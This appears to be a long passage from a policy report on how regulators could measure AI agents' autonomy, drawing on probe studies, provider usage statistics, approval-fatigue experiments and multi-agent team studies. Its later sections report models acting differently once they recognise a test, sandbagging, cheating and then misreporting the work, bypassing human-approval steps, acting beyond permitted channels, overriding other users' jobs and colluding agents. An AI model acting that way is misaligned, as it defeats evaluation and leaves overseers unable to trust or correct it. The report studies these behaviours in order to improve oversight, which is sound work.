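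- An agent is the source of its own actions. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not meet this condition, whereas a bird flapping its wings does. But formal tests for this depend on which variables the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own method.
- An agent has a goal. Any behaviour fits some goal, so a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C could have the goal of doing exactly that. Ruling out empty goals takes a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
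- An agent adapts to its experience. A fixed rule that links each input to an action is adaptive if any change in output counts. It is not adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

Since agency requires all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency also depends on the frame. They describe the argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

The premises are persuasive, but the conclusion may sound stronger than they justify. They show that reasonable frames can give different results for many systems, but not for all of them. An inspector would struggle to find a sensible frame in which a rock is an agent and a person is not. Two frames might also assign different amounts of agency to a pair of systems but rank them in the same order.

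A measurement that depends on a frame can still be useful. A car's speed depends on what it is measured against, and speed limits work because everyone measures speed relative to the road. A regulator could fix a frame for agents in the same way, by specifying what counts as part of the system and which goals to test. Grading the deployment instead of the model is one such choice. Abel and colleagues have no rule for choosing between frames, but they suggest one that might be drawn from Dennett, which is to choose the frame that predicts or explains the most. A regulator might prefer the frame that best predicts harm.

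Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively". In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system and is not a property of the system. They would rather put agents in realistic simulations with other agents and record what happens, without attributing goals to any of them. They accept that existing measures can be useful where their assumptions hold and researchers state them clearly. The lack of an objective measure matters less for oversight than it seems, because a regulator can use a score that predicts behaviour without having a theory of what the agent wants.

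*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) also notes that judgements of agency vary with the level of agency an observer has in mind. It rejects the intentional stance in favour of a theory in which agents themselves initiate their actions. Even if that theory is right, an inspector would need an observable sign that a system had initiated an action.

### Reading agency from inside the model

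In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph propose measuring three dimensions of agency from a model's internal activity instead of its behaviour. Preference rigidity is how consistent a system's preferences are across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions without asking a human. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal after a setback by trying another approach.

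For each property, a developer would record the model's internal activity in multi-step scenarios and train a probe, a simple statistical model that estimates the property from that activity. The developer could then shift the activity in a particular direction to raise or lower the property, using what Boddy and Joseph call an "agency slider". Earlier researchers had built similar controls for a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age, gender, education and social class. The main advantage of this approach is that a model might behave well during a test to pass it, but disguising its internal activity would probably be harder.

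Boddy and Joseph report no experiments and say the approach still needs validation. The closest test is *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026), which built probes for five traits, including autonomy and persistence, in an open-weight Qwen model. Yap ran 1,800 simulated tasks with different kinds and strengths of steering. Increasing autonomy cut the model's requests for help from about 1.04 per task to 0.12 and raised its other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. These results are encouraging for applying the approach to independent operation. Persistence had the least accurate probe, and steering it produced no significant change in behaviour.

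Yap's other results raise problems for the proposal. All five controls mainly affected whether the model acted alone or deferred to the user, so three separate sliders may not be possible. The probes for risk-taking and for eagerness to use tools were almost equally accurate, but steering worked only for tool use. A probe can therefore track a trait without identifying what causes it. However, the study covers only one model, and Yap measured persistence by counting turns in tasks that allowed at most five, which left little room to persist.

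Arghal and colleagues also used a probe to reconstruct a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity as it moved, with about 70% of the squares correct. On average, 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been right if that map had been accurate. This suggests that many failures came from an inaccurate internal map and not from weak pursuit of the goal, although some matches would occur by chance with only four possible moves. Altering the activity in a single layer of the model had no effect on its choices.

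Rajcic and Søgaard tried probing up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks, but classifiers given the networks' raw weights could not identify which task each had learned. This is weak evidence against agency sliders, because they would read a model's activity while it runs, not its weights. Their broader point, that different systems can pursue the same goal through very different internal processes, is harder to answer. Boddy and Joseph hope to make scores comparable across models by defining one unit as one standard deviation of a probe's reading over a standard set of scenarios. But one standard deviation could be a much smaller change in independence for a model that rarely acts independently than for one that often does.

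### What a regulator could use today

A regulator could not yet base a legal threshold on any of these measures. Most of the experiments used small grids or simulated blocks, and none compared scores with the harm that deployed systems caused. MEG may be practical for a narrow system that already has a good simulator. Internal probes require access that usually only the developer has. Agency ceilings or insurance premiums based on probes would also need scores that mean the same thing for different models.

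*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a test that gives a system 0 to 4 points for each of purpose, foresight, volition (acting on its own initiative), commitment over time and coherence, then averages them and assigns one of five levels. In a hypothetical example, an agent that drafts contracts scores 3.0, exactly the minimum for the second-highest level. A rater who gave it one point less for foresight would lower its average to 2.8 and drop it a level. Chiappetta and Mahari say that they have not validated the test and that the reliability of human scoring is unresolved. An inspector could use the five headings as a checklist, with the scores kept separate, but should not base any decision on the average.

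An inspector could now run only the tests that need nothing more than the agent and a safe copy of its tools. One is to change what a tool does, announce the change and see whether the agent adapts. The other is to compare how well the agent does a step in isolation with how well it does the same step within a whole task. For the refund agent, both would take a few days and a few hundred invented complaints. They would show whether the agent responds to what its payments actually do and whether it skips checks it can make, but not whether a clerk should approve those payments.

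## Measuring autonomy from usage records

Records of a deployed agent's work can show how long it runs before a person intervenes, which actions people approve and how often they stop it. Such details show how much autonomy people give the agent in practice, which neither its code nor a test fully reveals. But the records are usually split among the companies that provide the model, the agent and its tools.

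### What a model provider can see

Anthropic's February 2026 study used two sources of data. One was the company's public API, through which other companies' software uses its models. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, such as requests to edit a file or send an email. For each call, it had the conversation so far and the customer's standing instructions to the model. It could not reliably link separate requests into one session or see whether anyone reviewed the result afterwards, and it often could not tell a real action from a simulated one.

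The other source was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The company could follow its sessions from start to finish, including the user's approvals and interruptions. But Claude Code is a single product, used overwhelmingly for software engineering. Because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, they used a Claude model to classify it and checked the results against internal data where they could.

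Records of single calls can badly misrepresent how autonomous a whole job is. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) found that, in a large log of purchasing decisions, a much higher share of single steps than of complete cases was suitable for automation. The shares differ because a case needs a person if any of its steps does. If a case has ten steps and each has an independent 95% chance of needing no human involvement, only about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰) finish without a person. A provider that saw only the steps would report human involvement in 5% of them, although people were involved in about 40% of the cases.

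### Turn length, approvals and interruptions

A turn in Claude Code starts when the agent begins working and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed during the study. But the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

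Those rare turns matter most for oversight, because they give an agent the most time to act before anyone looks. Their length also depends on who is using the product. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, and Anthropic suspects this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. The figure could therefore fall without any individual user supervising more closely. It could also fall because models generate text faster. Anthropic sells a mode that makes one of its models generate text 2.5 times as fast, which would cut a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating text to 18 minutes.

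At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, looking only at approvals would make supervision seem to have collapsed, and looking only at interruptions would make it seem to have tightened. The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic concedes that experienced users may just attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually committed and may have worked differently from the start.

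The agent also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

On the public API, a human appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic calls these figures upper bounds because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, for instance when a person's message was only content for the agent to moderate. But the classifier would also miss anyone who reviewed the work later in the customer's own software, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

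### Risk and autonomy scores

Claude also scored each sampled API call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that nothing bad happens if the action goes wrong, and a 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means that it is operating independently. Anthropic set no rigid criteria for the levels and relied on Claude's general judgement, so it treats the scores as comparisons rather than precise measurements. It then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged the scores within each cluster.

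| What the agents were doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks of a system's health | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Planting disguised code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

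The health checks run almost entirely on their own and can do very little damage. The agents that move chemicals mostly follow instructions, but a mistake could injure someone. A regulator who allocated inspectors by autonomy would send them to the health checks first. Anthropic chose these clusters because they were extreme, so they are weak evidence of how closely risk and autonomy are related overall. They are enough, however, to rule out using one as a substitute for the other.

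The individual scores may be unreliable. An average risk of 2.2 looks low for trading cryptocurrency, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. It believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. It also left out clusters with too few customers to protect their privacy, so the results would not show a single company running an unusually dangerous agent, which a regulator would particularly want to find.

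Only 0.8% of the sampled actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is reassuring about the typical action, but it still amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. The share of jobs that include an irreversible action could also be much higher. If every job consists of 199 file edits followed by an email to a customer, 0.5% of actions are irreversible, but every job includes one. Long coding sessions with many small edits account for a large share of the actions in a sample of this kind.

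### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concluded that there is a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It gave two main pieces of evidence.

First, the longest turns grew smoothly, without jumping when new models came out. This suggests that autonomy depended on users' trust, their choice of tasks and improvements to the product, as well as on the model. But it doesn't show that the agents would have succeeded with more freedom. Users may have kept their requests small because they correctly judged that larger ones would fail.

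Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People were giving the agent more autonomy and getting better results. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much more autonomy the agent could have handled in December, and Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

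Anthropic also contrasted its longest turns, which ran for about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. It warned against comparing running time directly with human working time, and converting between them could remove the gap entirely. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared matched tasks on two Perplexity products and estimated that the agent cut completion time from 269 minutes for a person with a search tool to 36 minutes. At that ratio, 42 minutes of running time would correspond to about 5.2 hours of human work. The comparison with METR's figure is therefore weak evidence for an overhang, though the Perplexity estimate is not evidence against one, because the ratio for coding may be very different.

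Comparing different uses of similar technology gives stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rated the AI's autonomy from 1 to 5 and found it was higher in Claude Code than in chat and Anthropic's Cowork product for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher when both groups ran on Anthropic's Sonnet models, so the product seems to matter at least as much as the model.

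*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's staff with outside users of Codex, the company's coding and work agent. In one week in June, 28.6% of the staff who used Codex had five or more agents running at once at some point. About two thirds of outside users never ran more than one at a time. OpenAI's staff have training, no usage limits and colleagues who build the tool, so their habits are a poor predictor of how people at an ordinary company would use it. Still, the gap suggests that many outside users could delegate more than they do.

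None of this shows that the extra work would be good. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers committed only 59% of agent-produced code to their projects, and that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. An experiment could test the overhang directly by randomly assigning users to different approval settings for the same tasks and comparing the errors in the finished work.

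When there is an overhang, autonomy can rise sharply without a new model. Regulators would miss this rise if they required a fresh assessment only when the model changes.

### What changed later in 2026

The SWE-chat data provide an independent check on Anthropic's figures. The Stanford researchers collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The sessions cover eight widely used coding agents, but the figures below include only Claude Code so that they can be compared with Anthropic's.

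| Measure | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile turn | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns that users interrupt | 5% to 9%, rising with experience | 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on who writes the code |
| Agent's questions compared with users' interruptions | Questions more common | Questions less common, at about 3% of turns |

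In both sources, most turns are very short and a few last close to an hour. The sources differ on whether the agent or the user is more likely to stop the work. They cover different users and months and use different definitions, any of which could explain the conflicting results. Until someone resolves the conflict, regulators should be wary of relying on an agent's tendency to ask questions as a safeguard.

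People also began delegating larger tasks. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of sampled individual Codex users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026.

Turn length is less informative when a user runs several agents at once. If three agents each work for 40 minutes at the same time, the longest turn is 40 minutes, but the user has two hours of work to check. Johnston and colleagues therefore added up running time across agents. The median OpenAI employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours on June 11, while employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day. The calculation includes gaps of up to 30 minutes within a turn, so an agent that waits 20 minutes for approval would probably count as working.

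Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) instead examined who makes the decisions, which is closer to what the ladders of autonomy are meant to grade. Across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Claude took around ten actions per prompt on average. This rose to about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and fell to about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

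That study covers only interactive sessions, and Anthropic acknowledges that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. The Codex figures for running time also leave out agents that run in batch scripts. The excluded agents are presumably among the least supervised, so both datasets may understate autonomy where it is greatest.

The largest change came on August 14, when new Claude Code sessions on several plans began to start in "auto mode" by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In this mode, a classifier rather than the user reviews each action, and it blocks those that seem dangerous. If it blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. One reason for the change was that users had been approving 97% of permission requests, so they may not have read them carefully. As of June, a quarter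 of interactive sessions already started with permission checks bypassed.

The auto-approval rate from February therefore no longer measures the same thing. A rise after August could reflect the new default rather than growing trust. The rate could also mix sessions where a classifier checks every action with sessions where nothing does. Later studies would need to record whether a person, an automated check or nobody approved each action.

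### What the refund agent's logs would show

Suppose the shop pays 400 refunds a day. The 40 above $200 average $500 and the rest average $50. The agent takes about 30 seconds on each refund.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median turn | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Refunds a clerk approves before payment | 400 of 400 | 40 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
| Share of the money a clerk approves | 100% | 53% | 0% |
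| Interruptions while the agent works | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Turn length and interruption rate are the same for all three versions, the latter because nobody watches the agent while it works. In version 3, an interruption rate of zero would look like flawless service even if half the refunds were wrong. The approval rate differs clearly between the versions, but it depends on whether it is measured by number of refunds or by amount of money. In version 2, the clerk approves a tenth of the refunds but more than half of the money refunded, and a regulator concerned about the shop's losses would prefer the figure based on money.

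The shop's records could also show whether version 2 splits large refunds to avoid the clerk. An inspector would search for orders with several refunds that are each under $200 but total more. Unlike a test, this search would cover real complaints.

For version 1, the inspector would also want to know what the clerk does with the drafts. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), the evidence for a claim that a human controls an agent's actions includes the time taken to approve proposals, the share edited and the share rejected. A shop could easily record all three, but if the clerk works in the payment system, the model's provider would probably see none of them.

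### Who could collect records across providers

Anthropic and OpenAI can each study only the agents that use their own models. If the shop switched from one company's models to the other's, its agent would disappear from the first company's data and appear as a new deployment in the second's. The businesses that run agents could keep continuous records, but some agent products lack the tools for this. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents in their index offered no usage monitoring, or only notified users when they reached a usage limit.

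Outside organisations can fill some of the gap. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines usage data from Claude Code with records from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Baumann and colleagues rely on volunteers, so they can cover several providers and publish the data. However, their sample consists of early adopters who work in public, and companies with something to hide would not volunteer.

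Governments can instead monitor the tools that agents use. Stein, at the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the number of public servers that let agents make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The institute developed this monitoring with the Bank of England. Over 16 months, tools that act on the world rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. These figures cover agents from any provider, and a regulator could use them to spot agents moving into a new field. However, a download shows only that someone installed a tool, not that an agent used it or that anyone approved what it did.

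Payment companies may be best placed to keep records for agents like the shop's. They process the refunds whichever model the shop uses, and they know which payments were later reversed. They would not know whether a clerk had approved a refund unless the shop told them, but a regulator could require shops to attach that information to each payment. The shop might still label an automated approval as a human one. An inspector could catch the cruder cases by comparing approvals with the clerks' working hours, since 400 approvals labeled as human would be hard to explain on a day when no clerk worked.

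## Where behaviour misleads about agency

Tests and usage records are both ways of inferring how much agency a system has from what it does. The inference can fail even if the tester follows the procedure perfectly and the records are complete. An agent may behave differently in a test than in deployment, a simple program may look like an agent, and a clerk may sign off every refund without really deciding any of them. Agents that behave well alone may behave badly together, and good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another.

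### Agents that can tell a test from real use

Capable models can often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test (413 did) or from real use (333 did). Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

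That experiment measures whether a model recognises a test when asked. Nobody asks the refund agent while it is working, so testers usually search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. The absence of such remarks is hard to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%.

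Looking inside the model does not yet solve the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models it covers differs between test prompts and real ones. This difference shows that a model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but not that it recognised a particular test. To know when a model took a prompt for a test, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open-weight Qwen model to print a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it did so, and to keep the subject out of its written reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried for reading the model's internal activity predicted the sign reliably. This result is weaker evidence about tests of agents, because in one condition the model printed the sign on 99.7% of questions from a multiple-choice exam but on none of the tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents.

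Recognition matters only if it changes what an agent does. Suppose version 2 of the refund agent splits 30% of the large claims it takes to be real, to avoid asking the clerk, but only 5% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises a share *a* of the test claims, the tester will measure

splitting rate = a × 5% + (1 − a) × 30%

If the agent recognises 60% of the test claims as tests (*a* = 60%), the measured rate of splitting is 15%. If a newer model recognises 90%, the measured rate falls to 7.5%. The agent would appear to split claims half as often, but it would still split 30% of real claims, assuming that it never mistakes a real claim for a test.

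The size of this effect in real models is uncertain. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

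An agent that recognises a test may still misbehave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model internally treated a scenario as a fake test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. In other cases it behaved well and never mentioned the test. A tester who sees an agent make an unauthorised payment could therefore be seeing something it would not do to a real customer.

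*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices were better or worse, or by how much. A regulator would need that information to correct a score.

An agent might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. An assisted evaluation would then understate how much the agent can do alone. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether sandbagging can be detected. A red team trained five models, some to underperform on certain tests and others to act as decoys, and a blue team had to find the underperformers. The blue team could first read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, and could later retrain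 the models. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in ordinary use found no sandbagging, although a model that hid its abilities well might escape such monitoring.

A badly designed test can hide a model's ability even if the model does nothing to hide it. Li and colleagues found that using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best questions for each, lowered scores by up to 0.08. The wording of a question could also make a large difference. On transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost never gave the "test" answer when asked about the motivation behind the exchange, but gave it more than 89% of the time when asked where the same transcripts came from. Someone who had asked only about motivation would have concluded that the model could not recognise these tests.

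Testers can make tests more like actual use by replaying real complaints instead of inventing them. They can also run each test twice, once with a line announcing that it is a test. If the results differ greatly, the score probably won't predict how the agent behaves in the shop. Similar results are only weak evidence that it will, because the agent may have recognised the test both times. A stronger check would be to add invented complaints to the shop's live queue and compare the agent's decisions there with its decisions in the test.

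### Activity that only looks like agency

A script that checks a payment system once a minute will make about 10,000 tool calls in a week without choosing anything. In a usage log, it may look the same as an agent that considers each time whether a check is worthwhile. Some of the automated health checks that Anthropic's February study rated as highly autonomous may have involved very little choice.

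The difference between a script and an agent shows up when something goes wrong. In one incident Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site until an automated check stopped it. A simple script would have returned an error or tried the same drive again. An inspector could create a similar obstacle for the refund agent by having the payment tool reject a refund. A script would stop there, whereas an agent might offer a voucher, split the payment or look for another tool. Knowing how long the system had already been running would be little help in predicting its response.

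Language models are also harder to judge than scripts because they talk fluently about their goals and reasons. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words to find where that activity differed from what the model wrote. In some transcripts, the model answered questions about its inner life while internally treating the answers as a rehearsed performance. In others, it reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action that it had apparently already decided to take. These transcripts came mostly from an early version of the model, and Anthropic had already flagged them as concerning, so they don't show how common such cases are. But they are a good reason not to treat an agent's account of its deliberation as a record of how it decided.

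An agent's account of its actions can also be wrong. In runs that automated graders had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2 misreported which numbers its code used. Its explanations were so convincing that when peralice skimmed the runs, the graders seemed to be at fault, and the misreporting became clear only on closer inspection.

People readily describe shapes moving on a screen as chasing or fleeing from each other, so they are likely to see intentions in software that apologises and promises to do its best. An inspector might give a higher grade to a chatty version 1 that can't pay anyone than to a version 3 that pays out thousands of dollars without comment. To guard against this, raters could grade the agent's tool calls and their results before reading anything it wrote. If the grade rises after they read the text, they should be able to cite a fact in it that justifies the change.

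### A person who approves without deciding

Most of the ladders lower an agent's grade if a person approves its actions, on the assumption that the person would stop a bad one. But people may accept a machine's proposal instead of checking it, a tendency known as automation bias. They may also tire of checking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention.

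Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, but this rate alone does not show that they are careless. Careful users would have the same rate if 3% of requests were bad and they rejected only those. Distinguishing careful users from careless ones requires planting bad requests and counting how many users approve.

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Fatigue probably explains the decline, but not why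 testers failed to reject about 83% of the early commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its automated check was better than manual review. Even so, real users would have to be several times more careful than the testers for their approval to be a strong safeguard.

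Anthropic's records of real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. People who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, and flagged sessions are not typical.

Suppose version 1 of the refund agent writes 400 drafts a day, 16 of them wrong, and the clerk catches errors no better than Anthropic's testers. The clerk would stop about two of the wrong drafts and pay the other 14, while version 3 would pay all 16. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale puts the two versions two levels of autonomy apart, but customers and the shop's accountant would hardly notice the difference. A clerk who knows the products might do much better than the testers. The shop could test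 this by planting a few wrong drafts each week and recording how many the clerk catches.

Asking people less often, and about larger decisions, may help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. The 39% suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch, because they may reject a plan when they would just prefer a different one. Version 2 follows the same principle by sending the clerk 40 refunds a day instead of 400.

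### Teams that behave unlike their members

A company that runs several agents together cannot combine their individual scores into a score for the team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model. In one task, both had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They were told that the software should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

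The two goals conflict. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient, because the other 73 would still cost $500 each. The agents therefore had to decide which goal mattered more. Each team had a manager and eight coders, and a typical combination of model and set-up had about 30 runs. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation.

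| Model | Sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent | Recommended articles free of misinformation, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About 5 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
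| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A regulator could not have predicted either result from a test of the model alone, or from the result on the other task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder worked on one part of the software, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Averaged across the five models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. Adjusting statistically for those three behaviours reduced the difference to about 4 points. The explanation fits the news task less well, because there the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

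The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and put one coder in charge of its safety, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, teams with this remedy caught about 32 percentage points more of the cases than the ordinary team did. Neither peer review among the agents nor a group chat reliably helped. All the models were Anthropic's, so the remedy may work differently with other developers' models.

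Agents that serve different people have another problem, because no one may be responsible for the group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios where several users shared a resource. It compared teams of agents, one for each user, against a single coordinator that served everyone. In one environment, researchers' agents shared a limited overnight computing budget. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%.

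An inspector who tested one agent with one user would have missed two problems. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, whereas those based on Opus 5 never did.

The remedies depended on the cause. When personal assistants placed a group order, one user's special request nearly always reached the agent placing the order, but often too late for the agent to read it. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for rerunning them. In a simulated clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from about 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. So separate agents do not have to do worse, but Paliskara and colleagues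 warn that a shared workspace may have nobody to appoint a leader or write the instructions.

Copies of one model may also make the same choice when they should make different ones. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) examines groups of nine agents given the same evidence. Giving each agent a different number raised average completions from 5.04 to 7.25 for a Gemini model, presumably because it led the agents to choose differently. It made no difference to Claude Haiku, whose agents all chose the same option every time.

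When agents check each other's work, oversight depends on whether they miss the same errors. If three reviewers each miss half of all errors independently, all three will miss only one error in eight (0.5³). If they are copies that miss the same errors, together they will still miss half. A company that multiplied the copies' individual miss rates would greatly overstate the team's safety.

An operator may not know that its agents are acting as a group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated and acted together.

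Suppose the shop splits version 3 of the refund agent into three agents. The first reads complaints, the second calculates the refund, and the third pays whatever amount it receives. The first can't change anything, the second only produces a number, and the third has no discretion. An inspector who graded them separately might give all three low grades, although together they do everything version 3 does. A shop might split an agent this way to get a lower grade, or because it is a tidy way to build software. In both cases, the inspector should grade and test the agents together, using as many as the shop actually runs. That is much harder when the agents belong to different companies, because no single company operates the whole group.

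### One behaviour, several goals

Suppose the refund agent pays promptly and gets almost every refund right. Its goal may be to pay customers what they are owed, or to close complaints as quickly as possible. If nearly all complaints are honest, both goals lead to the same payments. The goals lead to different behaviour when a claim looks suspicious and checking it would take time.

Random testing can easily miss cases where the two goals lead to different decisions. If such cases make up a share *d* of complaints, the probability that *n* random complaints include none is (1 − d)ⁿ. When *d* is 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 complaints and still 5% for 300. If the shop starts selling phones and a fifth of the new complaints are suspicious, a difference that hardly mattered before could become expensive within days. Twenty complaints written so that the two goals lead to different decisions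 would be more informative than hundreds of typical ones.

Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass steps that required human approval. A model might do this because it is too eager to finish its task or because it wants more control over its surroundings. An overeager model should bypass an approval step mainly when the step is in its way, whereas one that seeks control should also explore its permissions when nothing is blocking it. Mythos 5.1 did slightly less of this unprompted exploring than Opus 5. Anthropic treats that as weak evidence of overeagerness, which seems about right, since a model that wanted control might have learned that exploring attracts attention.

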